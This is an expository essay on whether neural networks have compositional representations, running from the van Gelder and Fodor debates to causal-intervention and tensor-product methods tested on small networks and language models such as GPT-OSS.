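Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, replied that there are two ways to build a complex representation out of parts. In *concatenative* compositionality, the parts are still present in the result, as "P" is present in "(P & Q)". *Functional* compositionality requires only general, effective and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering the parts from the whole.

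His example comes from Gödel numbering, which assigns a number to every formula in logic. If "not" has the number 3 and "P" the number 5, then "not P" has the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. The numeral 1944 doesn't contain a 3 or a 5, but anyone can recover both by factorising it.

Van Gelder counts tensor products as functional. In the matrix [1 0; 1 1] for "cats chase dogs", the columns are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The second column happens to be the vector for dogs, but neither column is the vector for cats. We get that vector only by subtracting the second column from the first. Van Gelder summarizes the point as "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

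He argues that such codes can still resemble each other in ways that reflect how they were built, and that these resemblances could help explain systematicity in networks. He concedes that connectionists had scarcely begun to design processes that use them. Defining a code with recoverable parts is much easier than building a network that reasons with it.

### Can absent parts be causes?

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin attacked Smolensky's proposal on this point in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted 1991). The written sentence "Jack loves Jill" contains the word "Jack", which can have effects, but a network's tensor product code for the same fact need not contain the vector for Jack. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the vector cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain why the network treats related thoughts in related ways.

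*Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (McLaughlin, 1997) partly answered a reply by Smolensky, who by then held that the vectors encode classical trees. In his view, the structure of these trees explains compositionality without acting as a cause. *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (Fodor, 1997) also rejected this view.

But a part that isn't literally present can still affect the output in a way that we can state and test. Suppose a later layer of the network applies the unbinding vector (1, −1) to extract the subject. We can replace cats with dogs in the subject role by adding (dogs − cats) ⊗ subject, which is [−1 0; 1 0], to the code for "cats chase dogs". The result is [0 0; 2 1]. Unbinding now gives dogs as the subject, and dogs is still the object, so the network behaves as if the sentence had been "dogs chase dogs".

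The filler in the subject role can explain a network's output even if, as Fodor and McLaughlin could reply, the real causes are the four numbers in the matrix. The real causes in an ordinary computer are voltages, but we still say that a program printed a name because the name was stored in a certain variable. That explanation is useful because it covers many different patterns of voltage. The explanation about the filler is useful in the same way if it holds for many fillers and sentences.

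Another of their objections is that a vector can be split into components in many ways. The matrix [1 0; 1 1] is cats ⊗ subject plus dogs ⊗ object, but it is also (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) plus (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1), which has different fillers and roles. Guarini answers that the same problem arises for classical systems. Nothing in the string "Jack loves Jill" prevents a machine from splitting it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". The machine splits it correctly because its designers built it to use the spaces, and a network can likewise have connections that unbind vectors in one particular way. This is a good answer, but it means that the vector alone doesn't determine what its parts are, so we also have to know how later layers use it.

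Fodor and McLaughlin's remaining objection is that connectionism doesn't guarantee systematicity. In a passage Guarini quotes, they grant that Smolensky could wire a network to represent aRb (that a stands in relation R to b) if and only if it can represent bRa, but they say he could equally wire one to represent aRb if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini replies that "connectionist architecture" is too vague a term for this to prove much, and that a network built to use tensor products does guarantee systematicity.

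Both points seem right. But nobody builds tensor products into an ordinary language model, and training might not produce something equivalent, so researchers have to examine the trained network. If it combines and uses parts by a general rule, its representations are structured in an important sense, whether or not Fodor would have called the system classical.

### Three claims about structure

"This network's representations are structured" can mean at least three things, and each needs stronger evidence than the one before.

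The weakest claim is that *the parts can be decoded*, meaning that a probe can recover which filler occupies which role from a sentence's activations. This rules out a plain sum of concept vectors, but not atomic pairings. If cats-as-subject has its own direction, a linear probe can find it and will still work on new sentences with cats as the subject. A probe powerful enough to memorise its training examples could even succeed on a network that gave every sentence an arbitrary vector.

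A stronger claim is that *one general rule combines the parts*. The same operation must produce the code for cats-as-subject, dogs-as-object and every other pairing, and the parts must be recoverable from the result. Van Gelder's functional compositionality requires at least this. The tensor product is one candidate for the rule, but a network that doesn't fit it may still follow another.

A good fit doesn't establish the claim either, because the formula with W is very flexible. If every filler and every role has its own dimension, then each pairing has its own column in W. Those columns can hold any vectors, including a set of unrelated atomic features. The formula makes a risky prediction only if researchers limit the number of dimensions or test it on pairings they did not use to fit it. With a separate column for each pairing, the data would not determine the column for a held-out pairing,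 so the fitted formula could not make a reliable prediction about it.

The strongest claim is that *the model's own later computation uses the parts and the rule*. Fodor and Pylyshyn required this when they said that a representation's structure must cause the system's behaviour, though the claim doesn't require the parts to be literally present. To test it, researchers have to change one part inside the network and check that the output changes as the rule predicts, while anything that depends only on the other parts stays the same.

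A network can satisfy the claim about a general rule and fail this one. Two networks could encode sentences with the same tensor products. The first network's later layers unbind the subject, while the second's have memorised the complete matrices for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", along with the right answer for each. Both networks answer correctly when asked who is chasing, and every probe gives the same results on both. If researchers insert the matrix [0 0; 2 1], for "dogs chase dogs", the first network answers "dogs", but the second has no stored answer.

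## What can causal interventions establish about content and structure?

A network that unbinds the subject of a sentence and one that has memorised whole sentences can give identical results on every probe. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something inside the network and observe the output. Editing an activation by hand requires knowing in advance how the network encodes information, but an *interchange intervention* avoids this by taking the new values from the network itself. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations at some site, such as a few neurons or a direction. Then they run it on another input, the base, replace the activations at that site with the recorded ones, and let the later layers finish the computation.

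### Choosing inputs that separate the hypotheses

Suppose a network adds three numbers. The base input is 1 + 2 + 4 and the source input is 3 + 5 + 6. If the site holds the sum of the first two numbers, the transplant replaces the base's sum of 3 with the source's sum of 8, and the output should be 8 + 4 = 12. If the site holds only the first number, the output should be 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. If it holds the total, the output should be 14.

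An output of 12 rules out the last two hypotheses, but the output would also be 12 if the site held the sum of the *last* two numbers, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. This happens because the first and third numbers both increase by 2 from base to source. Changing the source to 3 + 5 + 8 removes the ambiguity.

| What the site holds | Output with source 3 + 5 + 6 | Output with source 3 + 5 + 8 |
|---|---|---|
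| Nothing that later layers use | 7 | 7 |
| First number | 9 | 9 |
| Second number | 10 | 10 |
| Third number | 9 | 11 |
| Sum of first two | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of first and third | 11 | 13 |
| Sum of last two | 12 | 14 |
| Whole total | 14 | 16 |

A badly chosen pair of inputs can fail to distinguish between hypotheses. With the source 2 + 1 + 9, the first two numbers add up to 3, as they do in the base, so the hypothesis being tested and the hypothesis that the site does nothing both predict an output of 7. Researchers therefore need to list rival hypotheses before they choose their inputs.

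Transplanting the whole site can't show whether it holds the sum of the first two numbers or holds them separately and leaves the addition to later layers. The result is 12 either way, and choosing different numbers doesn't help. To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers can look for a smaller part of the site that carries only the first number, and transplant that. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports both outcomes. In a network that judges whether two objects are the same, the representation of sameness did not decompose into representations of the two objects. In a network that judges whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "animal"), what had looked like a representation of entailment decomposed into representations of the individual words.

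### Causal abstraction

A hypothesis about the adder can take the form of a small causal model with two rules: S is the first number plus the second, and T, the output, is S plus the third. Intervening on S means ignoring its rule and setting it to some value. The model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions on the two always match. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

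τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the causal model, and τ translates states of L into states of H. An intervention i on L corresponds to the intervention ω(i) on H. Running L under i and then translating its state must give the same result as running H under ω(i). In the example, i is the transplant, ω(i) sets S to 8, and T must be 12 in both results.

Real networks rarely match a model perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of base and source pairs on which the network gives the predicted output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable indicates that every intervention has the same effect in the network as in the model.

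Scores below 1 are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the adder's inputs are random digits, a site that holds only the first digit scores 0.1 on the hypothesis that it holds the sum of the first two, because the predictions agree only when the second digits match. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, a site that does nothing scores about 0.5. If the researchers never varied the second digit, the wrong hypothesis would score 1.

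### Distributed alignment search

The right site is often not a set of neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons encodes S and the third number, C, as

n₁ = 0.6S − 0.8C, n₂ = 0.8S + 0.6C,

and later layers recover S and C and add them. The base 1 + 2 + 4 gives the activations (−1.4, 4.8), and the source 3 + 5 + 8 gives (−1.6, 11.2). Transplanting the first neuron changes the output from 7 to 7.04, and transplanting the second changes it to 15.96. Neither is close to 12. But if we rotate the axes so that one of them measures S, which equals 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂, we can replace 3 with 8 along that axis and leave C alone. Rotating back gives (1.6, 8.8), and the network outputs 12.

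*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation. For a rotation R and a matrix D that selects some of the rotated coordinates, the new activation is

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source].

Gradient descent adjusts R, while the network's weights stay fixed, until the outputs after transplants match the causal model's predictions as closely as possible. Researchers then measure IIA on new pairs. In the original method, they have to choose how many coordinates D selects. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number as well, making the method practical for large language models.

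The method succeeded on a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought in children and animals. The network sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether they show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. According to Geiger and colleagues, no grouping of neurons in a trained network corresponded to these steps, but a correspondence appeared after a rotation.

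DAS selects a direction because transplanting activations along it produces the predicted outputs. A direction can meet this condition even if the network doesn't rely on it in ordinary use.

### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with a network that has three hidden units and outputs whatever number it receives. The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output, say with a weight of 2, but is always zero. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. An input of 1 therefore produces the activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 produces (5, 0, 5).

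We can also transplant along the direction halfway between the axes of the first two units. Transplanting from the second input to the first adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction encoded the input. But the first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is 0 for every input. The transplant changes the output only because it uses variation in the first unit to move the second away from 0.

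The same thing can happen in language models. In *indirect object identification*, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must continue with "Juana". *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP layer. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP slightly increased it (−8% on the same measure).

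*Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than patching the whole site, so such a discrepancy doesn't always expose an illusion. Measuring the size of the edit doesn't help identify illusions either, because the edit in the three-unit example is only half as long as the natural difference between the two activations.

Makelov and colleagues suggest two more specific checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that has no causal connection to the output and patch only the rest. In the example, this leaves the second unit, which is zero for both inputs, so the effect disappears. If patching still has a similar effect, that is evidence against the illusion. The second check is to measure how much the remaining part of the direction varies across ordinary inputs.

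*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues, who argued that these illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating interventions, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The reply has some merit, because changing the direction in the toy network does change the output, and a learned direction in a real network will usually include some part that later layers ignore, even if the rest is genuine. But a claim that the network *uses* a direction, in the sense that matters for representation, is a claim about its ordinary operation. Makelov and colleagues are right on that question, because the toy network doesn't use the second unit.

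### Activations that never occur naturally

Interventions of every kind also risk pushing activations outside the range that the network produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this happens often. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of a point on the disc's right edge with the second coordinate of a point at its top gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. The paper also reports tests of three methods in use: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. All three produced activations that differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

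Some of this divergence is harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive, changing it from 2 to 5 doesn't affect them, even if 5 never occurs naturally with the other coordinates' values.

But Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which the divergence misleads. Natural inputs of class A activate either the first or the second of three units, and inputs of class B activate none. When the researchers add the average difference between the classes to two class B activations, the network classifies both as A. One is classified through the first unit, as a natural input would be, but the other is classified as A only because the third unit switches on, which no natural input causes. The difference can't be detected from the output alone. An edit can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the edited activation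 leads to a third answer, C, in contexts where a natural activation would not.

One remedy is to move the edited activation to the nearest point between natural class A activations. In the example, this removes the misleading effect. However, that point is the midpoint of the two natural class A activations, and the network doesn't classify it as A either, so an activation can lie between natural activations without being natural.

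Grant and colleagues instead add a penalty during DAS training that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, alignments with less divergence also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. They stress that reducing divergence does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

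Tests of structure probably can't avoid divergence altogether, because they are meant to combine familiar parts in ways the network may never have produced. A network that composes its representations by a general rule should handle some of these combinations.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to find the site. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and it is false for some networks. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. We might therefore want more flexible *alignment maps*, the reversible functions that convert activations into new coordinates.

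Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction on the map, the notion becomes trivial. Given any algorithm and any network that satisfy five assumptions, some alignment map makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network, at least for interventions whose values come from running the network on actual inputs. The assumptions are:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text and digital images.
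- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output can result from some activation.
- The network is wide and deep enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so the algorithm and the network give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are fairly mild. They prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail because a language model may have tokens it can never rank first, but earlier work suggests this is rare.

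The adder shows how the proof works. Because every input has its own activation, a complex enough map can encode the entire input in each new coordinate. Suppose we transplant one coordinate from 3 + 5 + 8 into the run on 1 + 2 + 4. No single input produces the resulting mixture, so we can let the map turn it back into any unused activation. The proof chooses one from which the later layers output the answer that the hypothesis predicts. That answer is 12 if the coordinate is supposed to hold the sum of the first two numbers, and 14 if it is supposed to hold the sum of the last two. Both hypotheses then get a perfect score on the same network, because the map is in effect an enormous lookup table containing the algorithm's answers.

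The existence of a map doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They repeated the task with two pairs of objects, using both rotations and non-linear reversible neural networks as alignment maps. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the network's third layer. Earlier work had taken this drop as evidence about where the algorithm's variables are. The drop disappeared with the non-linear maps. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

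They then tested indirect object identification in Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. They hypothesized that the model records the order of the names in a variable and uses it to choose its answer. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size tested, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map achieved near-perfect IIA throughout training. Rotations achieved near-perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained.

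A high IIA on a random network cannot be evidence that the network learned an algorithm. The alignment map must have solved the task itself, using information about the input that the random layers preserved. Overly powerful probes have the same problem, which interventions had seemed to avoid.

A map restricted to rotations may miss variables that a network encodes in other ways, but if any map is allowed, success is meaningless. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

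### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

As a control, researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained, randomly initialized copy of the network, using the same number of training examples. If the map scores as well there, the result on the trained network is not evidence of what it learned. Sutter and colleagues point out that even rotations sometimes score above chance on random models, so linear methods need this control too.

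Researchers can also report how IIA rises with the map's complexity, instead of a single score. In Pythia, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, which suggests that training made the relevant variable easier to reach. Sutter and colleagues are somewhat inclined to treat the close match between the rotation's score and the model's own performance as evidence for linear representations, but say they cannot justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have partly learned the task themselves.

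Neither method selects a unique algorithm. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several of its subspaces. Two rival algorithms could both do much better on the trained network than on the random one.

Testing a map on new inputs is more demanding, provided they differ from the training inputs in a way that matters to the claim. The maps in the Pythia experiments worked on new sentences, but when Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, IIA was low. A map that had found a variable for the order of the names should have worked whichever names were used. This is the crucial test for claims about structure, because if a part can fill a role only when the map has been trained on that pairing,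 the pairing may just be an entry in a lookup table.

### What representation adds

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and don't think it refutes the causal account of implementation. Even a contrived map gives a researcher complete control over the network in principle, which they count as implementation. But they deny that every implementation explains what a system does.

They illustrate this with a circuit for the task with two pairs. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. It never computes whether the second pair matches, though one could infer this from the other two results. Under a suitable translation, the circuit would still count as implementing the algorithm that checks both pairs. But to set the variable for whether the second pair matches, researchers would have to replace whole functions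 in the circuit instead of changing a value.

An explanation also has to cover untested cases. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying she represents whether two faces have the same expression and compares that with the result for the shapes. If she has learned the general algorithm, she should also succeed with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, her internal state represents at most sameness within a limited domain. Geiger and colleagues argue that we can expect such generalisation only if the vehicles are native to how the system works. A lookup table built for shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect success with arrows.

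Some evidence suggests that vehicles found with linear maps pass this test. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating causal variables helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task. For example, the task might be to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

Their account also allows for error, but only if we prefer a less accurate abstraction of the network, perhaps because it is simpler or predicts more. Suppose a network matches the simple algorithm except on one unusual pair of objects, which it treats as the same although they differ. We want to say that it misrepresents the pair, but a more complicated algorithm with an exception for that pair fits the network perfectly, and by that algorithm the network makes no error.

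The earlier wildlife camera example shows that this is the disjunction problem again. Suppose the network outputs "cat" whenever its unit fires, and researchers transplant the unit's activation from pictures chosen at random. The hypothesis that the unit represents *cat* makes the wrong prediction for the 40 foxes at dusk in every 1,000 pictures, so its IIA is 0.96. The hypothesis *cat or fox at dusk* has an IIA of 1, so choosing by IIA favours the wider content.

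### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

An intermediate score can mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong for every input, or that it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing these cases. The method builds a graph of inputs, connecting two inputs if transplants in both directions give the predicted outputs. It then searches for a group in which nearly all pairs are connected, and trains a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to that group.

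In their first example, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each of the three statements is true half of the time. Using DAS, they found a site in the middle of the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph showed a large group of inputs for which "o₁ and o₂" was false. For these inputs the final answer is simply o₃, so a site that holds only o₃ can be mistaken for one that holds the answer. If the three statements are independent, such a site would score about 0.81 across all inputs, close to the 0.78 they measured.

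Li and colleagues therefore added "o₁ and o₂" to the hypothesis as a separate variable. DAS found a site for it with near-perfect accuracy, and they found o₁ by repeating the procedure on a weaker, earlier site. They recovered the whole algorithm this way, starting from a hypothesis that contained only the output.

High accuracy on a selected group of inputs does not by itself show that a hypothesis is correct. Within the first group, "the site holds the answer" and "the site holds o₃" predict the same outputs, so a near-perfect score there cannot favour either. The failure of transplants between groups distinguishes them. The classifier also matters, since a large enough collection of inputs is likely to contain some group on which a bad hypothesis happens to work. Because Li and colleagues analyse only inputs that the model answers correctly, their procedure can find failures of an interpretation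 but not cases in which the model misrepresents something.

### From use to content

An interchange intervention provides strong evidence of use in Harding's sense if it succeeds on inputs where the rival hypotheses predict different outputs, and if the result passes the checks for dormant pathways, random networks and new inputs. This is better evidence than removing information and seeing performance drop, because the hypothesis has to predict a particular new output. Damage to the network might change an output of 7 to almost anything, but it is unlikely to change it to 12 and also produce the right sums for hundreds of other pairs.

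Such a result is also evidence about structure. If transplanting the sum of the first two numbers leaves the third number's contribution intact, the later layers treat the sum and the third number as separate parts. This doesn't show that the network combines all its parts by one rule. To establish that, an experiment has to change roles as well as fillers.

Causal interventions may not settle what a feature represents, because several contents can have the same causal profile. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses an *equivalence class* when the available interactions with the model cannot distinguish them. Better data can shrink some of these classes. For example, if every pair of texts that differs in sentiment also differs in topic, researchers cannot isolate either, but they could write pairs that differ in only one.

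For other classes, no further texts would help. The sum of the first two numbers always equals the total minus the third, even after a transplant, so no interchange could show that the adder's site represents one rather than the other. An interchange also couldn't show whether the site represents a number or its written numeral. Geiger and colleagues assume that the network's inputs and outputs have contents, and that the states in between inherit theirs from these, so if the inputs stand for numbers, the site stands for a sum. A theory of content would have to explain why the inputs stand for numbers, whether by appeal to training history, information or the people who use the network.

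## Can a network's vectors be rebuilt from parts and roles?

An interchange intervention tests whether one site holds one variable. To test whether a network composes its representations by a general rule, researchers also need a method that accounts for the whole vector. McCoy and colleagues attempt this with a method called DISCOVER. They write a formula that builds a vector from parts and roles, replace the network's own vector with the result, and check whether the output is still correct.

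### Substituting a formula for an encoder

McCoy and colleagues' first example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder reads up to six letters and compresses them into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector alone. They trained ten copies from different random starting weights, and all ten reversed every list in the test set. The vector must therefore contain both the letters and their order.

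The first step is to choose a *role scheme*, a hypothesis about which positions the network distinguishes. The letters are the fillers. The table shows the role that each of five schemes gives to M in the list Q M Z C.

| Role scheme | Role of M | Roles in total |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third-to-last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | second and third-to-last | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
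| Bag of words | present | 1 |

The second step is to fit the formula. Each letter and each role gets a vector of 20 numbers. The tensor product formula combines these into a matrix of 400 numbers, and an affine map (multiplying by W and adding b) reduces the 400 to 64. Gradient descent adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the results are as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. The network's own weights stay fixed, and the fitting doesn't use the decoder's outputs.

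In the third step, the researchers give the decoder the formula's vector for each new list instead of the encoder's. Finally, they measure the share of lists that the decoder still writes entirely correctly, which they call the *approximation accuracy*.

With bidirectional roles, it was at least 99.98% for all ten copies. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, while left-to-right roles and the bag of words did poorly. This makes sense because the network reverses lists, so a letter's distance from the end determines its place in the output.

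Left-to-right roles contain enough information to identify any list, so they didn't fail because something was missing. They failed because the formula is restrictive. With left-to-right roles, it implies that

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z),

because Q in first place and S in second place cancel out. A network that counts from the end will violate this equation, since Q is third-to-last in Q M Z but second-to-last in Q S.

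### Where the formula fits and where it doesn't

McCoy and colleagues repeated the analysis with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving it (taking letters alternately from the two ends). One network was a transformer whose decoder received only a single vector, so that vector had to hold the whole list. Bidirectional roles gave an average accuracy above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 0.973 in the other. The bag of words did badly in all twelve.

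The neighbours scheme always did worse than the bidirectional one, although its 729 roles give the formula far more numbers to adjust. This is evidence that success doesn't come from flexibility alone. The comparison is imperfect because the neighbours scheme gives A A B A A A and A A A B A A the same code. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles don't have this defect and are equal in number, yet they often differed greatly in accuracy.

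The researchers also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. Even the bag of words fitted these networks reasonably well, so the method can detect when a network relies little on order.

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method under a different name, with more mixed results. For recurrent networks trained to copy lists of digits, accuracy was above 0.99 with bidirectional roles, 0.87 with left-to-right roles and 0.11 with right-to-left roles. None of the six role schemes tested worked well for networks that read each list in both directions, although these networks also copied only 83% of lists correctly.

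The same paper applied the method to four sentence encoders of the time. On most tests, a bag of words approximated them about as well as any structured scheme did. The researchers conjectured that these encoders stored which words were present and incomplete information about their arrangement. A good fit for a recent model is therefore not guaranteed.

### Seven language models

A language model produces one vector per token at each layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. In the 2026 work, McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop, the first position where information about the whole sentence is available. They studied seven open-weight models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, at five layers each.

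They first checked that the full stop's vector contains the sentence by training a new decoder to write out the preceding text from it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right. It was typically right more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and more than 50% of the time for complex sentences, where a single wrong word counted as a failure.

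They then gave this decoder vectors from a fitted formula. Accuracy on the simple sentences was again perfect when the roles were subject, verb and object. On lists, vectors built with 12 bidirectional roles did about as well as the model's real vectors. Vectors that used the preceding word as each word's role did substantially worse, even though that scheme had 301 roles.

On the complex sentences, roles based on grammar surprisingly did much worse than bidirectional roles, which record only a word's distance from each end of the sentence. This remained true when the researchers trained new decoders to output a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead of its words. The full stop's vector seems to encode mainly word order.

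The decoder was also more accurate on the formula's vectors than on the real ones it had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy on complex sentences rose from 0.71 to 0.96. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors have tensor product structure with some noise, and that the formula produces the structure without the noise. This is plausible, because the decoder must have learned to rely on something that the formula reproduces. But the formula is given the correct words and positions, so it restores any word that the model's vector has lost. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the full sentence could be recovered from the original vector.

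These experiments also can't show that the language models use the structure, because the researchers trained the decoder themselves. To show that, they had to let a language model continue from the substituted vectors.

### Replacing GPT-OSS's whole input

They did this with the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, on six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms, where the model picks the first of four conclusions that follows from two premises
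- predicting the output of a short Python program
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing sentences from the past to the present tense
- turning statements into yes-or-no questions

GPT-OSS answered correctly on 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passive sentences, and over 96% of the problems in each of the other tasks. The researchers fitted a formula for each of the model's 25 layers. They then used these formulas to replace the vectors at all layers at once, for every token that differed between problems or came after one that did, and let GPT-OSS write its answer.

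The most successful scheme assumes that each token's vector encodes that token and all earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" then contains the fillers "The", "spy" and "helped". Each role combines the filler's position with the position of the token whose vector encodes it. "Spy" therefore has the role *subject noun, as encoded at the verb* in the vector for "helped", and *subject noun, as encoded at the object noun* in the vector for "poet".

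This scheme did best on all six tasks. It fell furthest below GPT-OSS's own accuracy in arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points. The other schemes were a bag of words, bidirectional roles for all tokens so far, and two schemes in which each vector encodes only its own token. Those last two did worse, so GPT-OSS's vectors apparently combine information about several tokens.

The winning scheme had more roles than the bidirectional scheme on every task except syllogisms, where it had 1,772 to the bidirectional scheme's 1,956. The gap was largest on the Python task, at 3,771 to 1,329. But on that task, a scheme with only 99 task-specific roles, which encodes just one token per vector, also slightly outperformed the bidirectional scheme. The number of roles therefore can't explain all of the differences in performance.

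On the three language tasks, bidirectional roles did nearly as well as grammatical ones. It would be hard to tell from accuracy alone whether GPT-OSS was encoding grammar or word position.

### Moving a part to another role

The fitted formula also lets researchers edit one part of a vector. To change the last letter of Q M Z to U, they subtract the formula's code for Z in third place and add its code for U in third place. Soulos and colleagues introduced such edits in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019).

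Unlike the rotation in distributed alignment search, the DISCOVER formula is fitted only to reproduce the network's vectors, not to make edits give the right output. If an edit does give the right output, the analysis is therefore less likely to have solved the task itself, as overly flexible alignment maps can.

McCoy and colleagues report that replacing letters worked nearly perfectly in the small networks. In GPT-OSS, they tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In the Python task, changing which function the program calls worked 95% of the time.

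Other edits kept the fillers and changed their roles. Starting from "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers subtracted the code for "clever" as the subject's adjective and added the code for "clever" as the object's adjective. GPT-OSS should then respond as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

| What the edit moves | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two numbers in an expression, which swap places | 97.8% |
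| A letter, from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| An adjective, from object to subject | 98.0% |
| A prepositional phrase, from object to subject | 89.2% |
| A relative clause, from object to subject | 95.8% |

The last three rows come from the task of changing a sentence's tense. The relative clause is a hard case because the researchers must change many filler-role pairings and a verb in the output must change from singular to plural.

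These edits apply to the changed element's own vectors and to those of all later tokens that should contain the element. When the researchers edited only the element's own vectors, changing the filler still worked almost as well, but changing the role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word and to spread information about its position in the structure over later tokens.

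Unlike the original transformer, GPT-OSS doesn't add position vectors to the residual stream. It uses position only when attention compares tokens, so the role edits can't work simply by changing a built-in position code.

### Sentence structure or word order?

The edits could still work by moving a word a certain number of places. To test this, the researchers constructed pairs of edits that make the same change to word order but different changes to grammar. One edit changes

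"The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" to "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".

The other changes

"The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" to "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place. Grammatically, the first moves it from a phrase that describes the subject to the object itself, and the second moves it from the object into a phrase that describes the object. Each edit should also work on the other sentence if only word order matters, but should fail there if grammar matters.

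The table gives two success rates for each condition, one for each sentence in the pair.

| Task, phrase and direction of the move | Matching edits | Swapped edits |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, prepositional phrase, later | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Passive, prepositional phrase, earlier | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Passive, relative clause, later | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Passive, relative clause, earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.07 |
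| Tense, prepositional phrase, later | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
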